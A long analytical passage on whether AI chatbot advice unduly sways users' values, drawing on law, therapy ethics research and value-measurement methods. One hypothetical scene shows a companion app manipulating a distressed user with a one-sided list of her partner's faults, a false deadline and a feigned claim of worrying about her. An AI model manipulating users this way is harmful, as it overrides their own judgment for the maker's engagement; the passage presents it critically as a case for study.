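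Lord Nicholls's test is whether a person has in fact placed enough trust in another, whatever type of relationship they have. Someone who asks three chatbots and picks the answer she likes knows she is typing to a program and does not trust it as she would a solicitor. But most of the South Korean job seekers who had confided in an AI system also acted on its advice, which suggests a fair amount of trust. Months of nightly talks with a companion app make a much stronger case than one midnight exchange with a general chatbot, which is a weak one.

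Based on the experiments on mood, we cannot infer that Dana's judgment was weakened and that she was easily led just because she was crying. We would also need to know, for example, whether she was exhausted, blaming herself, or cut off from friends. Dependence can be enough for undue influence even if her reasoning was sound.

The premise about interests applies more plausibly to the company behind the chatbot than to the chatbot itself. The chatbot gains nothing when Dana leaves Chris, but the company may gain if she renews a subscription or spends her evenings chatting. Human therapists also earn money when clients come back, and we do not call therapy undue influence for that reason, partly because therapists work under rules meant to protect the client. A commercial interest matters only if it changes the advice, which could happen without anyone planning it if the company trains the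 chatbot to produce whatever users like in the moment.

The argument may not need this premise. Suppose Dana's mother wants nothing for herself but frightens Dana into leaving, for Dana's own good. Most people would still think the mother had done something wrong. A lawyer would probably want to keep the premise, since Lord Nicholls described the typical abuser of trust as someone who prefers his own interests. But self-interest is merely helpful evidence when deciding whether Dana's choice was her own.

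The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. People leave partners every day for ordinary reasons, and if Dana had been thinking about it for a year, her leaving would need no special explanation. It would need one if she had been content on Friday and by Monday had left Chris, resigned from her job and stopped speaking to her sister, all because of two cancelled weekends. Even then, nobody could rerun her weekend with a different chatbot to see whether she would have chosen differently. But researchers can randomly assign many people to conversations that contain the same reasons and differ only in pressure or flattery. If the groups' choices differ, the pressure or flattery swayed some people, though researchers still won't know which ones.

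Even among people, manipulation can involve only a faint intention. This weakens the objection that, even if all four premises are true, the conclusion fails because a chatbot has no intentions and manipulation needs a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Marcia Baron, who thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to, and her behaviour still looks manipulative.

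Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer ignores whether the method shows people real reasons. Software that tests many notifications and keeps those that bring users back may settle on some that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. On Klenk's view, they are manipulative even though software chose them. Other philosophers say such software manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame its designers for not taking enough care.

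An adviser's intentions matter a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but much less for deciding whether the choice was Dana's own. If needless fear made her leave, it did so regardless of whether the adviser was a manipulator, a careless friend or an AI.

### The same advice by two routes

Suppose Dana has one of two conversations, both of which end with advice to stay with her sister for two weeks and then decide about Chris. She follows the advice either way.

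In one version, she uses a general chatbot, which asks how often Chris has cancelled before and whether she has told him how much these weekends matter. It points out that it has heard only her side. It mentions that some distance might show her whether she misses him, and that Chris might take her going as the end of the relationship. Then it suggests she sleep before doing anything.

In the other version, Dana is using a companion app she has talked to every night for four months. It tells her it has been worrying about her all evening. It lists eleven earlier complaints about Chris from its stored memory, all accurate, but none of the good evenings. When Dana mentions that Chris nursed her after an operation, it replies that guilt keeps women in bad relationships. It says her friends would only tell her to put up with him. It adds that if she doesn't leave tonight she never will, and she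 packs at two in the morning.

The companion app fits the argument well because Dana trusts it, she is tired, and its maker would gain if she confided in the app instead of Chris. Her reasons support a two-week break about equally in both versions, but the app's list and false deadline, rather than those reasons, explain why she packs at two in the morning.

The hidden-influence definition covers the one-sided list, because Dana cannot easily see what the app left out, but it doesn't cover the deadline, which she can see. Noggle's definition covers both, since the list distorts her attention and the deadline inflates her fear. The app's claim to have been worrying all evening is deceptive, but removing it would hardly make the conversation acceptable.

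The companion's advice could still be right. If Chris has been slowly cutting Dana off from her friends, two weeks away may be what she needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which a man manipulates a woman into keeping her own resolution to stay away from an abusive partner. It seems plausible that he acts rightly on balance, and also that an honest method would have been better. The general chatbot's advice could be a mistake if one calm talk would have mended things, but that wouldn't make it undue influence. A researcher who recorded only the final recommendation couldn't distinguish bad advice from undue influence.

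### What European law prohibits

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act could apply to AI advice. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, but this ban does not require proof that it impaired their decision-making.

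The second ban uses a fixed list of the kind Luna criticises, and emotional distress is not on it. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, state that loneliness and grievances fall outside the list because anyone may experience them. The same reasoning would presumably exclude grief and break-ups. A user with a long-term mental impairment could qualify under disability, and a lonely pensioner could qualify under age. Losing Chris would presumably not qualify Dana for protection, although losing her job might, because temporary unemployment may also count.

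Article 5(1)(a) can still protect distressed users, and the Commission expressly says it may cover cases where a system exploits loneliness. One of the Commission's examples is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behaviour. The ban does not require anyone to intend the manipulation, and the Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because human judges rate them highly. But incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

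Most cases like Dana's would probably fail because they don't involve enough harm. The Commission interprets harm as significant damage to health, property or finances, and considers how severe, lasting and reversible it is. A regretted break-up or a shift in values would seldom qualify. An engaging companion stays legal if it poses no likely risk of serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, though, so judges may set a different threshold.

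Both bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices. The newest, in force since 2 December 2026, covers child sexual abuse material and AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, so it does not apply to advice.

The KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem. As Roeingh (2026) describes it in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, providers of AI companions and general chatbots open to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, the systems could not reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh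 points out that the proposal does not expressly address how companies train the models, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend.

*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) names laws affecting companion chatbots in California, New York and Connecticut. California's law allows private lawsuits, so users don't have to wait for a regulator to act. The California and New York laws deal mainly with telling users that they are talking to a machine and with responding to suicidal thoughts. Neither would stop a companion app from giving Dana a one-sided list of complaints about Chris.

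## How therapists influence clients' values, and the rules they follow

Therapists see distressed people alone, hear about partners who are not in the room, and earn their clients' trust over months. They could easily do to a client what the companion app did to Dana without noticing. Researchers have asked since the 1950s whether clients take on their therapists' values, and the professions have developed several ways to address the risk.

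### Do clients come to share their therapist's values?

The psychologist David Rosenthal published the first well-known study in 1955. He tested 12 patients and their therapists on moral questions about sex, aggression and authority, then retested the patients after treatment. Patients whom raters judged to have improved had moved towards their own therapist's answers, while those who had not improved tended to move away. The sample was tiny, and opinions about sex or authority are closer to attitudes than to general values such as security.

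Later studies had similar results. Wicker (1987), in a thesis on counsellors' religious values, describes research in which the self-ratings of clients who got better moved towards the therapist's ideal, even though these clients still described themselves in their own language.

Larry Beutler and his colleagues studied the question from the 1970s onwards and found that clients whose values differed most from their therapist's at the start tended to move furthest. Some of this movement may not be a real change in values. People with unusual first scores generally score closer to the average the second time, which looks like convergence if the therapist is near the average. Suppose Dana would normally rate loyalty at 60 out of 100, but fills in the first questionnaire the day after the quarrel and puts 40. Her therapist rates it at 65. Three months later Dana is back at 60, and a researcher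 records a move of 20 points towards the therapist, even if the therapist never mentioned loyalty. One way to check for this is to test whether clients move closer to their own therapist than to another therapist picked at random.

Recovery could also bring clients' values closer to their therapists' without any persuasion. According to Macmillan's *Culture and Values in Psychotherapy*, part of a psychology textbook, nearly all therapists try to increase their clients' openness, personal responsibility and sense of purpose. A depressed man who recovers may care more about these because he is no longer depressed, and his values would then be more like his therapist's.

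The bigger doubt is that the link between convergence and improvement may depend on who judged the improvement. In a 1990 review, Timothy Kelly concluded that convergence went with improvement mainly when therapists rated it, and not reliably when clients rated it or standard tests measured it. A therapist who thinks independence is healthy may well see progress when Dana moves out, even if Dana is sleeping worse.

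Therapists' ratings can differ from their clients'. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, a 2019 case study, follows a patient called L. through cognitive-behavioural therapy. L.'s own ratings of his symptoms and his problems with other people became reliably worse. His therapist's ratings of those problems suggested slight improvement, and the therapist scored his general functioning at 72 by the end, up from 70. A study that relied on the therapist's ratings would have counted L. as no worse, though one case cannot show how often such disagreement occurs, and nobody measured L.'s values.

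Kelly and Hans Strupp followed up the review in 1992 with a study of 36 patient-therapist pairs, using Rokeach's value survey. The pairs that began with moderately similar values did best. *Values in Psychotherapy*, a 1996 review, also associates good outcomes with values that are similar but not identical. If that is right, a client can benefit without coming to agree with the therapist, though some common ground probably helps them work together.

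Some clients probably move towards their therapist's values, but there is little reason to think the move itself does them good. A better test would randomly assign clients to therapists with known and different values, and have people who had never met the therapists rate the clients' improvement.

### Non-direction, professional codes and consent

In the 1940s, the American psychologist Carl Rogers argued that therapists should not direct their clients at all. He believed that people tend to grow in a healthy direction if someone offers them warmth, honesty and accurate understanding. If Dana asked a therapist who followed Rogers whether to leave Chris, the therapist would not answer or list her options. The therapist might say that Dana sounded tired of coming second. Dana would then correct that or say more, and any reasons she gave would be her own.

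It is harder to avoid directing people than Rogers hoped. In 1966 Charles Truax published an analysis of recordings from a long, successful therapy that Rogers had conducted. Raters judged that Rogers showed more warmth and empathy after some kinds of remark, such as those showing insight, than after others. As the therapy went on, the client made most of the favoured kinds of remark more often. The analysis covered only one client, who might have gained insight anyway. But any therapist or chatbot that reflects a person's words has to choose which ones to reflect.

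Professional codes are less demanding. The American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014) requires counsellors to know their own values and "avoid imposing" them on clients. It also bars counsellors from referring a client elsewhere solely because of the counsellor's own values, so a counsellor who disapproves of divorce can't turn away a client for considering one. A newer text on the association's website also contains the clause on imposing values. The association was still revising the 2014 code in January 2026, according to NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026).

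It is hard to say what counts as "imposing" a value. A counsellor who tells Dana that loyalty matters more than happiness is imposing one. A counsellor who looks more interested whenever she mentions moving out probably isn't, at least not knowingly, but may influence her more. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy distinguishes having values from imposing them. It recommends that therapists consult expert colleagues when a conviction is too strong to keep out of their decisions, but this helps only if they have noticed the conviction.

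The American Psychological Association (APA) has no enforceable rule against imposing values as such. Its current code includes a general principle that psychologists should respect self-determination and that people "whose vulnerabilities impair autonomous decision making" may need special safeguards. But the general principles are ideals, and the APA disciplines members only for breaking its more specific standards. The APA is rewriting this code too, and the programme for its August 2026 convention, *Ethics Committee Presents*, still referred to a draft. What appears to be that draft keeps the same division between principles and standards and adds that psychologists should consider their own biases when making ethical decisions.

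Another answer is to tell clients about the influence and let them decide. In 1986, the psychologist Alan Tjeltveit called clients' adoption of their therapists' values "value conversion". He worried much more about moral, religious and political values than about those that bear directly on mental health, such as taking responsibility for oneself. Clients don't go to therapists to change their religion, and therapists have no special competence to change it. In *Ethics and Values in Psychotherapy* (1999), he argued more broadly that therapists need traditional ethical theory to discuss ethical practice properly, because their work already has an extensive ethical influence on clients.

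Informed consent might mean telling Dana at the first session that this kind of therapy encourages people to voice their own needs, that some couples separate as a result, and that other kinds put more weight on repairing the relationship. She could then choose, although she would be doing so while distressed. The therapist also has to know which values the therapy favors. A company could give users similar notice about a chatbot only if it had first measured which values the chatbot's advice favors.

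### Deciding whether to steer

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, at first for people with drinking problems. The counsellor openly steers clients toward change by asking questions that invite them to argue for it ("What worries you about your drinking?"), reflecting those arguments back, and asking for more. People who hear themselves give reasons to drink less may become more committed to drinking less. In an experiment that Lisa Glynn and Theresa Moyers published in 2010, interviewers alternated within a session between seeking such statements and exploring what led people to drink. The drinkers gave more reasons to change when the interviewer was seeking them.

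If counsellors can use a method to talk a person out of drinking, they could presumably use it to talk Dana out of her relationship. Miller and Rollnick therefore ask counsellors to decide, before using it, whether they should steer the client. If not, they should aim for **equipoise**, which means deliberately not using their skill to favour either choice. Typical questions for equipoise are whether to have children or donate a kidney, but not whether to keep drinking and driving.

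To maintain equipoise, the counsellor asks about the good and bad sides of both options, gives each the same time, and reflects reasons for staying as carefully as reasons for leaving. In Dana's case, a counsellor who asked what she could no longer bear would also have to ask what she would miss.

Yet treating both options equally can itself influence the client. In 2015 Miller and Gary Rose reviewed research on asking people to list the pros and cons of a change. The exercise tended to reduce commitment to changing among people who were still undecided, but could strengthen it among those who had already decided. A balanced conversation might therefore make Dana a little more likely to stay with Chris if she is undecided. Equipoise is the counsellor's aim, and we can only learn whether the conversation changed the client's leaning by measuring it.

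Even so, equipoise is probably the most useful of these ideas for chatbots. A counsellor who follows Miller and Rollnick has to say which questions call for steering and why, whereas Rogers's therapist never steers and an ordinary adviser steers by habit. A developer can write a list of those questions and reasons, though applying it is harder.

### Remarks about the absent partner

William Doherty and Steven Harris, who study couple therapy at the University of Minnesota, have studied what they call relationship-undermining statements by therapists, such as saying that a client's partner will never change, that the partner has a personality disorder, or that the client would be better off leaving. They asked people who had seen a therapist about relationship problems whether the therapist had made such statements. Some clients recalled them from individual therapy and some from couple therapy.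 Clients who recalled them tended to report worse results for the relationship.

The finding does not show that the remarks caused the damage. Therapists are more likely to say such things about relationships that are already failing, and a client who has since divorced may remember the discouraging comments best. Some of the remarks may also have been true. The work does show that trained people, under codes that forbid imposing values, sometimes pass judgment on a partner they may never have met. A counsellor could say "He will never change" without feeling that it broke any rule, because it is a prediction and not a statement of values. But it may end a relationship that the client would have preferred to keep working on.

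### Can a therapist be neutral, and should they be?

Many writers on therapy think therapists can't be neutral about values. Wicker cites the view that every form of psychotherapy contains an implicit value system, and that value-free counselling is therefore a myth. A therapist needs some idea of what a better life would be in order to treat someone. Even telling a client "it's your decision" favours self-direction over tradition or obedience.

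So it matters which values therapists hold. Mayer and Oosthuizen (2018), in *Developing Value-Orientations in Family Therapy Trainees*, asked 65 trainees in Germany what was important to them and sorted the answers into Schwartz's categories. Over three years, the trainees mentioned benevolence values most often (192 times, including honesty 63 times and reliability 35 times), followed by self-direction. Dana's conflict between being reliable and being free would involve these two kinds of value. Mayer and Oosthuizen argue that the trainees were well aware of their values, contrary to earlier research on family therapists. But therapists who can list their values on a questionnaire may still not notice when those values affect a question they ask a client.

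The impossibility argument is right that therapists can't be perfectly neutral, but that doesn't mean they may as well steer clients. Judges can't be perfectly impartial either, and we still object when one takes a side before hearing the evidence. Asking a question that slightly favours independence is very different from telling Dana for an hour that guilt is keeping her with Chris.

Even where therapists can be neutral, clients in some cultures may not want them to be. Xing and Zheng (2025), in *Ethical dilemmas in the development of college psychological counseling*, write that clients in China often see the counsellor as an authority and expect guidance, and may drop out if they don't get it. Counsellors there often guide clients indirectly and conceal it. Xing and Zheng add that counsellors in Western countries try to stay neutral, but clients drift towards their counsellors' values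 without the counsellors realising. Many college counsellors in China have a further problem because they also teach, and are expected to educate students as well as counsel them.

If this account is accurate, concealment is the worst part, because a client who wants guidance could agree to receive it. It is less certain how many clients want guidance, and what kind they want. Ng and James (2013), in *“Directive Approach” for Chinese Clients Receiving Psychotherapy*, point out that much of the evidence came from therapists, not clients. They interviewed eight Chinese immigrants in a Canadian city, twice each, about therapy with Chinese therapists. The clients liked therapists who gave homework, analysed their problems, chatted, offered resources and passed on strategies that had worked for other people.

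Nearly all of that is help with reaching a goal, not instruction about which goals to have. A therapist can tell a client exactly how to raise a difficult subject with her father and still let her decide how much his approval should count. Eight people in one city can't represent Chinese clients generally, but the distinction between helping with goals and choosing them makes the objection much weaker.

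Macmillan's textbook notes that most therapists in North America, Europe and Australia reflect their culture's individualism, which often gives priority to personal desires. If a client says that her parents oppose her engagement, and the therapist keeps asking what *she* wants, she may learn to treat her parents' wishes as an obstacle, even though she had always counted them among the reasons for her decisions. A more neutral question would be how much weight she thinks their wishes deserve.

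### A client in danger from her partner

Suppose a client, Ruth, mentions that her husband checks her phone, controls her money and once held her by the throat. She says he is under strain and that she wants to be a better wife. Giving equal time to the reasons for staying and leaving would be a poor response. Reflecting back that wish would also be a poor response, because he may have taught her to see his violence as her failure.

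Therapists generally see someone in Ruth's position alone, because her husband may punish her at home for anything she says in front of him. They ask directly about threats, weapons and earlier injuries, and tell her that the violence is not her fault. Much of this corrects her beliefs without changing her values. Ruth may not know, for instance, that attempted strangulation is a warning sign that an abuser may later kill his partner.

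Telling Ruth to leave tonight could put her in more danger. In 2003 Jacquelyn Campbell and colleagues compared 220 women killed by partners or former partners with 343 women who had survived abuse. Women who had separated from a highly controlling partner had a much higher risk of being killed. A therapist would therefore usually make a safety plan with Ruth, ideally with a specialist in domestic violence. The plan covers where she would go, what documents and money she needs, and how to make arrangements without her husband finding out.

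The therapist can steer Ruth firmly towards safety and still let her decide the future of the marriage. The reason for this is practical as well as principled. Her husband already makes her decisions, and she would get no more practice in making them herself if the therapist took over.

A chatbot in the same position has less information. It can't see a bruise or tell whether the husband is reading over her shoulder. A saved conversation about leaving could also put her in danger if he checks the phone, so the chatbot should mention that risk early. Dana's complaint about two cancelled weekends contains no sign of violence, but asking whether she ever feels afraid of Chris would take one sentence and do little harm if she says no.

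### A client whose illness has changed what she values

People with anorexia nervosa restrict their food, often to the point of starvation, and intensely fear gaining weight. In 2006 Jacinta Tan and colleagues reported interviews with ten patients aged 13 to 21. Most did well on a standard test of competence to make treatment decisions. They understood the illness, the treatment and the risk of dying, and could reason about them. But for some, thinness had come to matter more than health, friendships and even survival. Tan and colleagues proposed calling such priorities "pathological values", meaning values that come from a mental disorder.

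If they are right, respecting a client's present values can mean following values that the illness produced. The danger is that a doctor could call any priority pathological if it seemed strange enough. Mountaineers and hunger strikers also put something above survival. Anorexia differs because doctors can diagnose it from other signs, including weight and the physical effects of starvation, and because the priority may arrive with the illness and weaken as the patient recovers. This test is harder to apply to someone who has been ill since she was twelve, because she has no earlier adult values to compare with.

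Patients' later views are some help. Angela Guarda and colleagues (2007) studied 139 people in hospital for eating disorders, of whom 46 said on admission that they did not need to be there. Two weeks later, 20 of the 46 had changed their minds. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the hospital had been trying to persuade them. But the other 26 were not persuaded, so treatment did not automatically produce agreement, which makes the agreement of the 20 somewhat more informative.

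Suppose a nineteen-year-old tells a chatbot that her mother is controlling, watches everything she does and won't let her live her own life, and asks how to set boundaries. Supporting her independence would be good advice for many people. But if she has an eating disorder and her mother is watching to make sure she eats, that advice helps her shut out the person making sure she does. A therapist would notice how thin she was, and might speak to her doctor or, with her consent, her mother. The chatbot would have to ask what her mother is worried about and rely on her to answer truthfully.

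### Which safeguards a chatbot could share

A therapist's **supervisor** might notice that Dana's therapist has taken a dislike to Chris. Companies can similarly have people or other AI models review conversations, and can review far more of them than any clinic could. But a reviewer would have to read months of one user's conversations to notice that a companion app keeps bringing up complaints and never the good evenings. Reading that much raises privacy problems, and a reviewing model trained on similar text may share the first model's leanings.

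**Licensing** is hard to apply to chatbots. The American Counseling Association describes counsellors as credentialed professionals with master's or doctoral training (*ACA Code of Ethics Preamble*) and expects them to work within the limits of their competence (*Professional Responsibility*). A general chatbot will discuss subjects as different as Dana's quarrel, Ruth's marriage and a tax return. A company may also replace the underlying model overnight, and a licence granted to the old model would be little evidence that the new one is competent. Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy in 2025 rather than licensing them, but the ban may not cover conversations like Dana's, because she never asked for therapy.

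Most therapists plan for therapy to end. Before it does, they review progress and talk about how the client will manage alone. A chatbot could do this on a smaller scale by suggesting that Dana take the question to a friend, or by not raising Chris again once she has decided. But a company that depends on subscriptions has little reason to build a chatbot that does this.

Individual therapists often hear only **one side of the story** too, which may help explain the remarks that Doherty and Harris collected. A couple therapist can hear both partners. A chatbot can ask Dana what Chris would say about the cancelled weekends and avoid diagnosing him. It should not ask Ruth what her husband would say, because she already spends too much time seeing things from his point of view.

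Therapists have formal **accountability**. A client can complain to a licensing board or sue, and the therapist can lose the right to practise. A chatbot has no licence, so any penalty has to fall on the company. A chatbot user may have better evidence than a client, because there may be a complete transcript instead of only a therapist's notes. But people complain only if they notice that something went wrong. If Dana has gradually come to share the chatbot's priorities, she may see nothing to complain about, and the company will learn of the change only if it measures her values or those of users like her.

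## How to measure a shift in values

To find out whether a chatbot has changed Dana's values, researchers need to give her the same questionnaire before and after the conversation, and compare her answers with those of similar people who did not talk to the chatbot.

### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz's current questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, describes 57 imaginary people in one sentence each, three for each of his nineteen values. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives the examples "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity. Dana would rate how much each person resembles her, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The method assumes that people can recognise their values in a comparison even if they have never put them into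 words. The questionnaire usually takes four to eight minutes.

The portraits don't mention a particular setting, because values are supposed to apply everywhere. But researchers can change the instructions to ask about one setting, such as family life. If Dana's answers shifted only in a version about partners, her attitude to relationships would have changed, but perhaps not her values.

In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed 53,472 people's answers to a values questionnaire. The questionnaire reliably measured 15 of the theory's 19 values in the vast majority of the groups, and two more in most of them.

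Someone who answers the same 57 questions twice in an hour may remember their first answers. Rahman and colleagues therefore split the questionnaire into three parallel forms, each with one portrait for each of the 19 values, so that nobody saw a portrait twice. They first gave all 57 portraits to 100 people. For each of Schwartz's four larger groups of values, scores from a single form correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire.

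Average scores differed between the forms by up to 0.37 points. If everyone filled in one form before the chat and another afterwards, that difference alone could be mistaken for a shift in values, so Rahman and colleagues varied the order of the forms. The short forms also have only one portrait for independence and one for reliability, which is too few to measure Dana's particular conflict well. A researcher would need the full questionnaire to do that.

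### Centring

Some people give high ratings to everything. Suppose Dana rates independence 6 and her average rating is 5, while her sister rates it 4 and averages 3. Both rate independence one point above their own average, so it has the same priority for each of them. Researchers usually correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from their score for each value, which is called centring. *AI and My Values* (2026), a study of casual conversations with an AI model, also uses centring.

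Centring can make one value appear to fall when only another has risen. If Dana raises her ratings of the three self-enhancement portraits on a short form by one point each, her mean over 19 portraits rises by 3/19, or about 0.16. Her centred score for self-transcendence then falls by the same amount, although she cares about other people as much as before. A careful study therefore also reports the original ratings.

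Centring also removes each person's mean rating. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a high mean can reflect more than a habit of ticking high numbers, because some people may be more guided by values in general. If a grieving widower came to care less about everything, all his ratings might drop by a point, but his centred scores would not change.

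### The personal-focus score

Rahman and colleagues combined the four groups of values into one number:

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

OC is the average rating for openness to change (including hedonism), SE for self-enhancement, CO for conservation and ST for self-transcendence. Each multiplier is the number of portraits in that group on a short form, so the first fraction averages the ratings of seven portraits with a personal focus and the second averages those of ten with a social focus. Face and humility count towards a person's mean rating but not towards this score. A positive score means that someone gives more weight to personal values than to social ones.

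Suppose a group averages 4.5 on openness to change, 3.5 on self-enhancement, 4.2 on conservation and 4.8 on self-transcendence before talking to a chatbot. The personal side is (18 + 10.5)/7 = 4.07 and the social side is (21 + 24)/10 = 4.50. Subtracting the social side from the personal side gives a score of −0.43. If self-enhancement rises to 4.2 after the conversation and nothing else changes, the personal side becomes 4.37 and the score becomes −0.13, a shift of +0.30.

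The example uses uncentred ratings, but centring them would give the same answer because it takes the same amount off both sides, and that amount cancels out in the subtraction.

A single score does not show which values changed. In this example, the whole +0.30 shift comes from self-enhancement, which covers success and power. These people do not value their freedom more than before, and their concern for others has not dropped, so the shift does not mean they became more independent or less loyal.

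### Change relative to a control group

People's answers can change without any advice. In trials of brief counselling about alcohol, for instance, people in the control groups commonly drink less afterwards. *Regression to the mean and alcohol consumption* (McCambridge, Kypri and McElduff, 2014) considers whether being asked about drinking makes people cut down, or whether the fall is partly a statistical artefact.

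The chatbot's estimated effect is the change in the chatbot group minus the change in the control group. If the controls in the example moved by −0.05, the estimate is 0.30 − (−0.05) = +0.35. The personal-focus score in Rahman and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of 0.837 at the start, so this would be a d of about 0.42.

What that effect means depends on what the controls did.

| Control group | What the comparison isolates | What it cannot separate |
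|---|---|---|
| No AI: people write about the problem alone | Everything that consulting the chatbot adds | The chatbot's information, its tone and the feeling of company |
| Fixed text: people read an AI-written passage about the problem | The live exchange, beyond reading AI-written text | The replies themselves from the extra time and thought they prompt |
| Unrelated chat: people talk to the chatbot about something else | Discussing the problem, beyond chatting with a friendly AI | The chatbot's advice from simply going over the problem |
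| Human adviser: people discuss the problem with a person | Whether advice from an AI has a different effect from a person's | The AI itself from differences in skill, speed and content |

Rahman and colleagues gave their control group a fixed passage that restated considerations already in the problem, under the same "AI assistant" heading that the chatbot groups saw. Participants who chatted spent about 3.7 minutes longer on this stage, so part of any difference could come from thinking for longer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used unrelated chat as the control. Participants discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot that was trying to change their ratings, and for other scenarios they chatted about unrelated topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

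Neither experiment had a human adviser. Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, noting that the effect they measured was still present after two weeks, while in earlier research the influence of other people's opinions wore off within about three days. Because this compares different experiments, researchers would need to test the idea by randomly assigning people to discuss the same problem with either a human or an AI.

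### Regression to the mean

Unusual first scores drift back towards the average, which can make clients seem to converge on their therapists' values. This is called regression to the mean, and the expected second score is:

average + correlation × (first score − average)

*Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of health research, describes corrections based on this formula. Suppose people rate how wrong an act is twice, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average is 6 both times, and the first and second ratings correlate at 0.5. Someone who first answered 8 will on average answer 7 the second time, and someone who first answered 4 will on average answer 5. If researchers told a chatbot to argue high ratings down and low ratings up, it would seem to have moved both people by a point even if they had ignored it.

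In *The need to control for regression to the mean*, Yu and Chen (2015) produced such an illusion on purpose. They had 13 students rate 280 faces for attractiveness and told them that the average rating of other students was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. Half an hour later, the students rated the faces again. A standard analysis found that they had moved towards the group ratings, which could not have influenced them. The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen took the first ratings into account.

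Real influence can occur alongside regression toward the mean. *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015) describes a similar task with 54 women, only half of whom saw the group ratings. Both halves seemed to conform, but the women who saw the ratings moved further, and that difference was the real influence.

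Teng and colleagues' chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, which are the same shifts that regression to the mean would produce. Averaging all the control ratings would hide this regression, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into high and low. Immediately after the chats, only the ratings that the chatbot had argued about had moved, so regression cannot explain the immediate effect.

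The two-week result is less certain. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings also fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not change. Teng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But if the control ratings were falling towards the persuaded ones, the gap was closing. A better test would take persuaded and control ratings that started equally high and compare their total change from the first rating to the last.

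*Regression to the mean* (2005) reports that the problem is worst when measurements are noisy and when researchers follow up only people selected for their first score. A study that recruited people on the night of a quarrel would select them in a similar way. Most of them would calm down anyway, and without a control group, researchers would attribute the change to the chatbot.

### Demand effects and dropouts

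Participants who guess what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Comparing them with a control group may not remove this effect if it is stronger in one group than the other. For example, people who have just discussed an act with a chatbot have an obvious reason to think the researchers expect them to rate it differently, but controls who talked about cats don't.

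It helps to hide the study's purpose from participants. Rahman and colleagues told participants that the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and explained the real aim afterwards. Teng and colleagues used an experimenter who did not understand Chinese, the language of the chats, so that participants would not feel judged. Teng and colleagues also found that participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and concluded that nobody had noticed the persuasion. That is weak evidence, because people can notice an argument without finding it especially convincing. Researchers could easily ask participants at the end what they thought the study was for.

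Dropouts can also hide an effect. If a chatbot makes 20 out of 100 people rate loyalty 20 points lower and leaves the other 80 unchanged, the average change is −4 points. But if half of those 20 are too upset to come back, the average change among the remaining 90 people is only −2.2 points.

All of Rahman and colleagues' participants finished, which is easier in a single session of about half an hour. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, 47 of 53 participants returned after two weeks. The six who didn't were similar to the rest in age, gender and first ratings, but six people are too few for a reliable comparison, and people who start out alike can still react differently. Researchers should also calculate how the result would change if the missing people's ratings had changed a great deal, or not at all.

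### Repeated conversations

The shift measured after one conversation is a poor guide to the effect of a companion app that someone uses every night, because shifts can accumulate. Suppose each session shifts a person's score by s, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift remains at the next session. After two sessions the total is s + rs, and after three it is s + rs + r²s. If the sessions continue, the total approaches s/(1 − r).

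A large shift that fades quickly adds up to little more than the effect of the first session. If each session shifts a person's values by 0.30 (s = 0.30) and only 10% of the shift survives until the next session (r = 0.1), the total levels off at 0.33. Most experiments would miss a shift of 0.05, but if 90% of it survives each time, it builds up towards 0.50, reaching 90% of that total in 22 sessions. Researchers who measure values right after a single chat could therefore misjudge the effect of months of use, whether they find a large shift or none.

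The formula assumes that every session shifts values by the same amount in the same direction. But people may get bored or start to resist, and a score can't rise past the top of a six-point scale. The fraction r also depends on the gap between sessions, so someone who chats nightly keeps more of the shift than someone who chats once a month.

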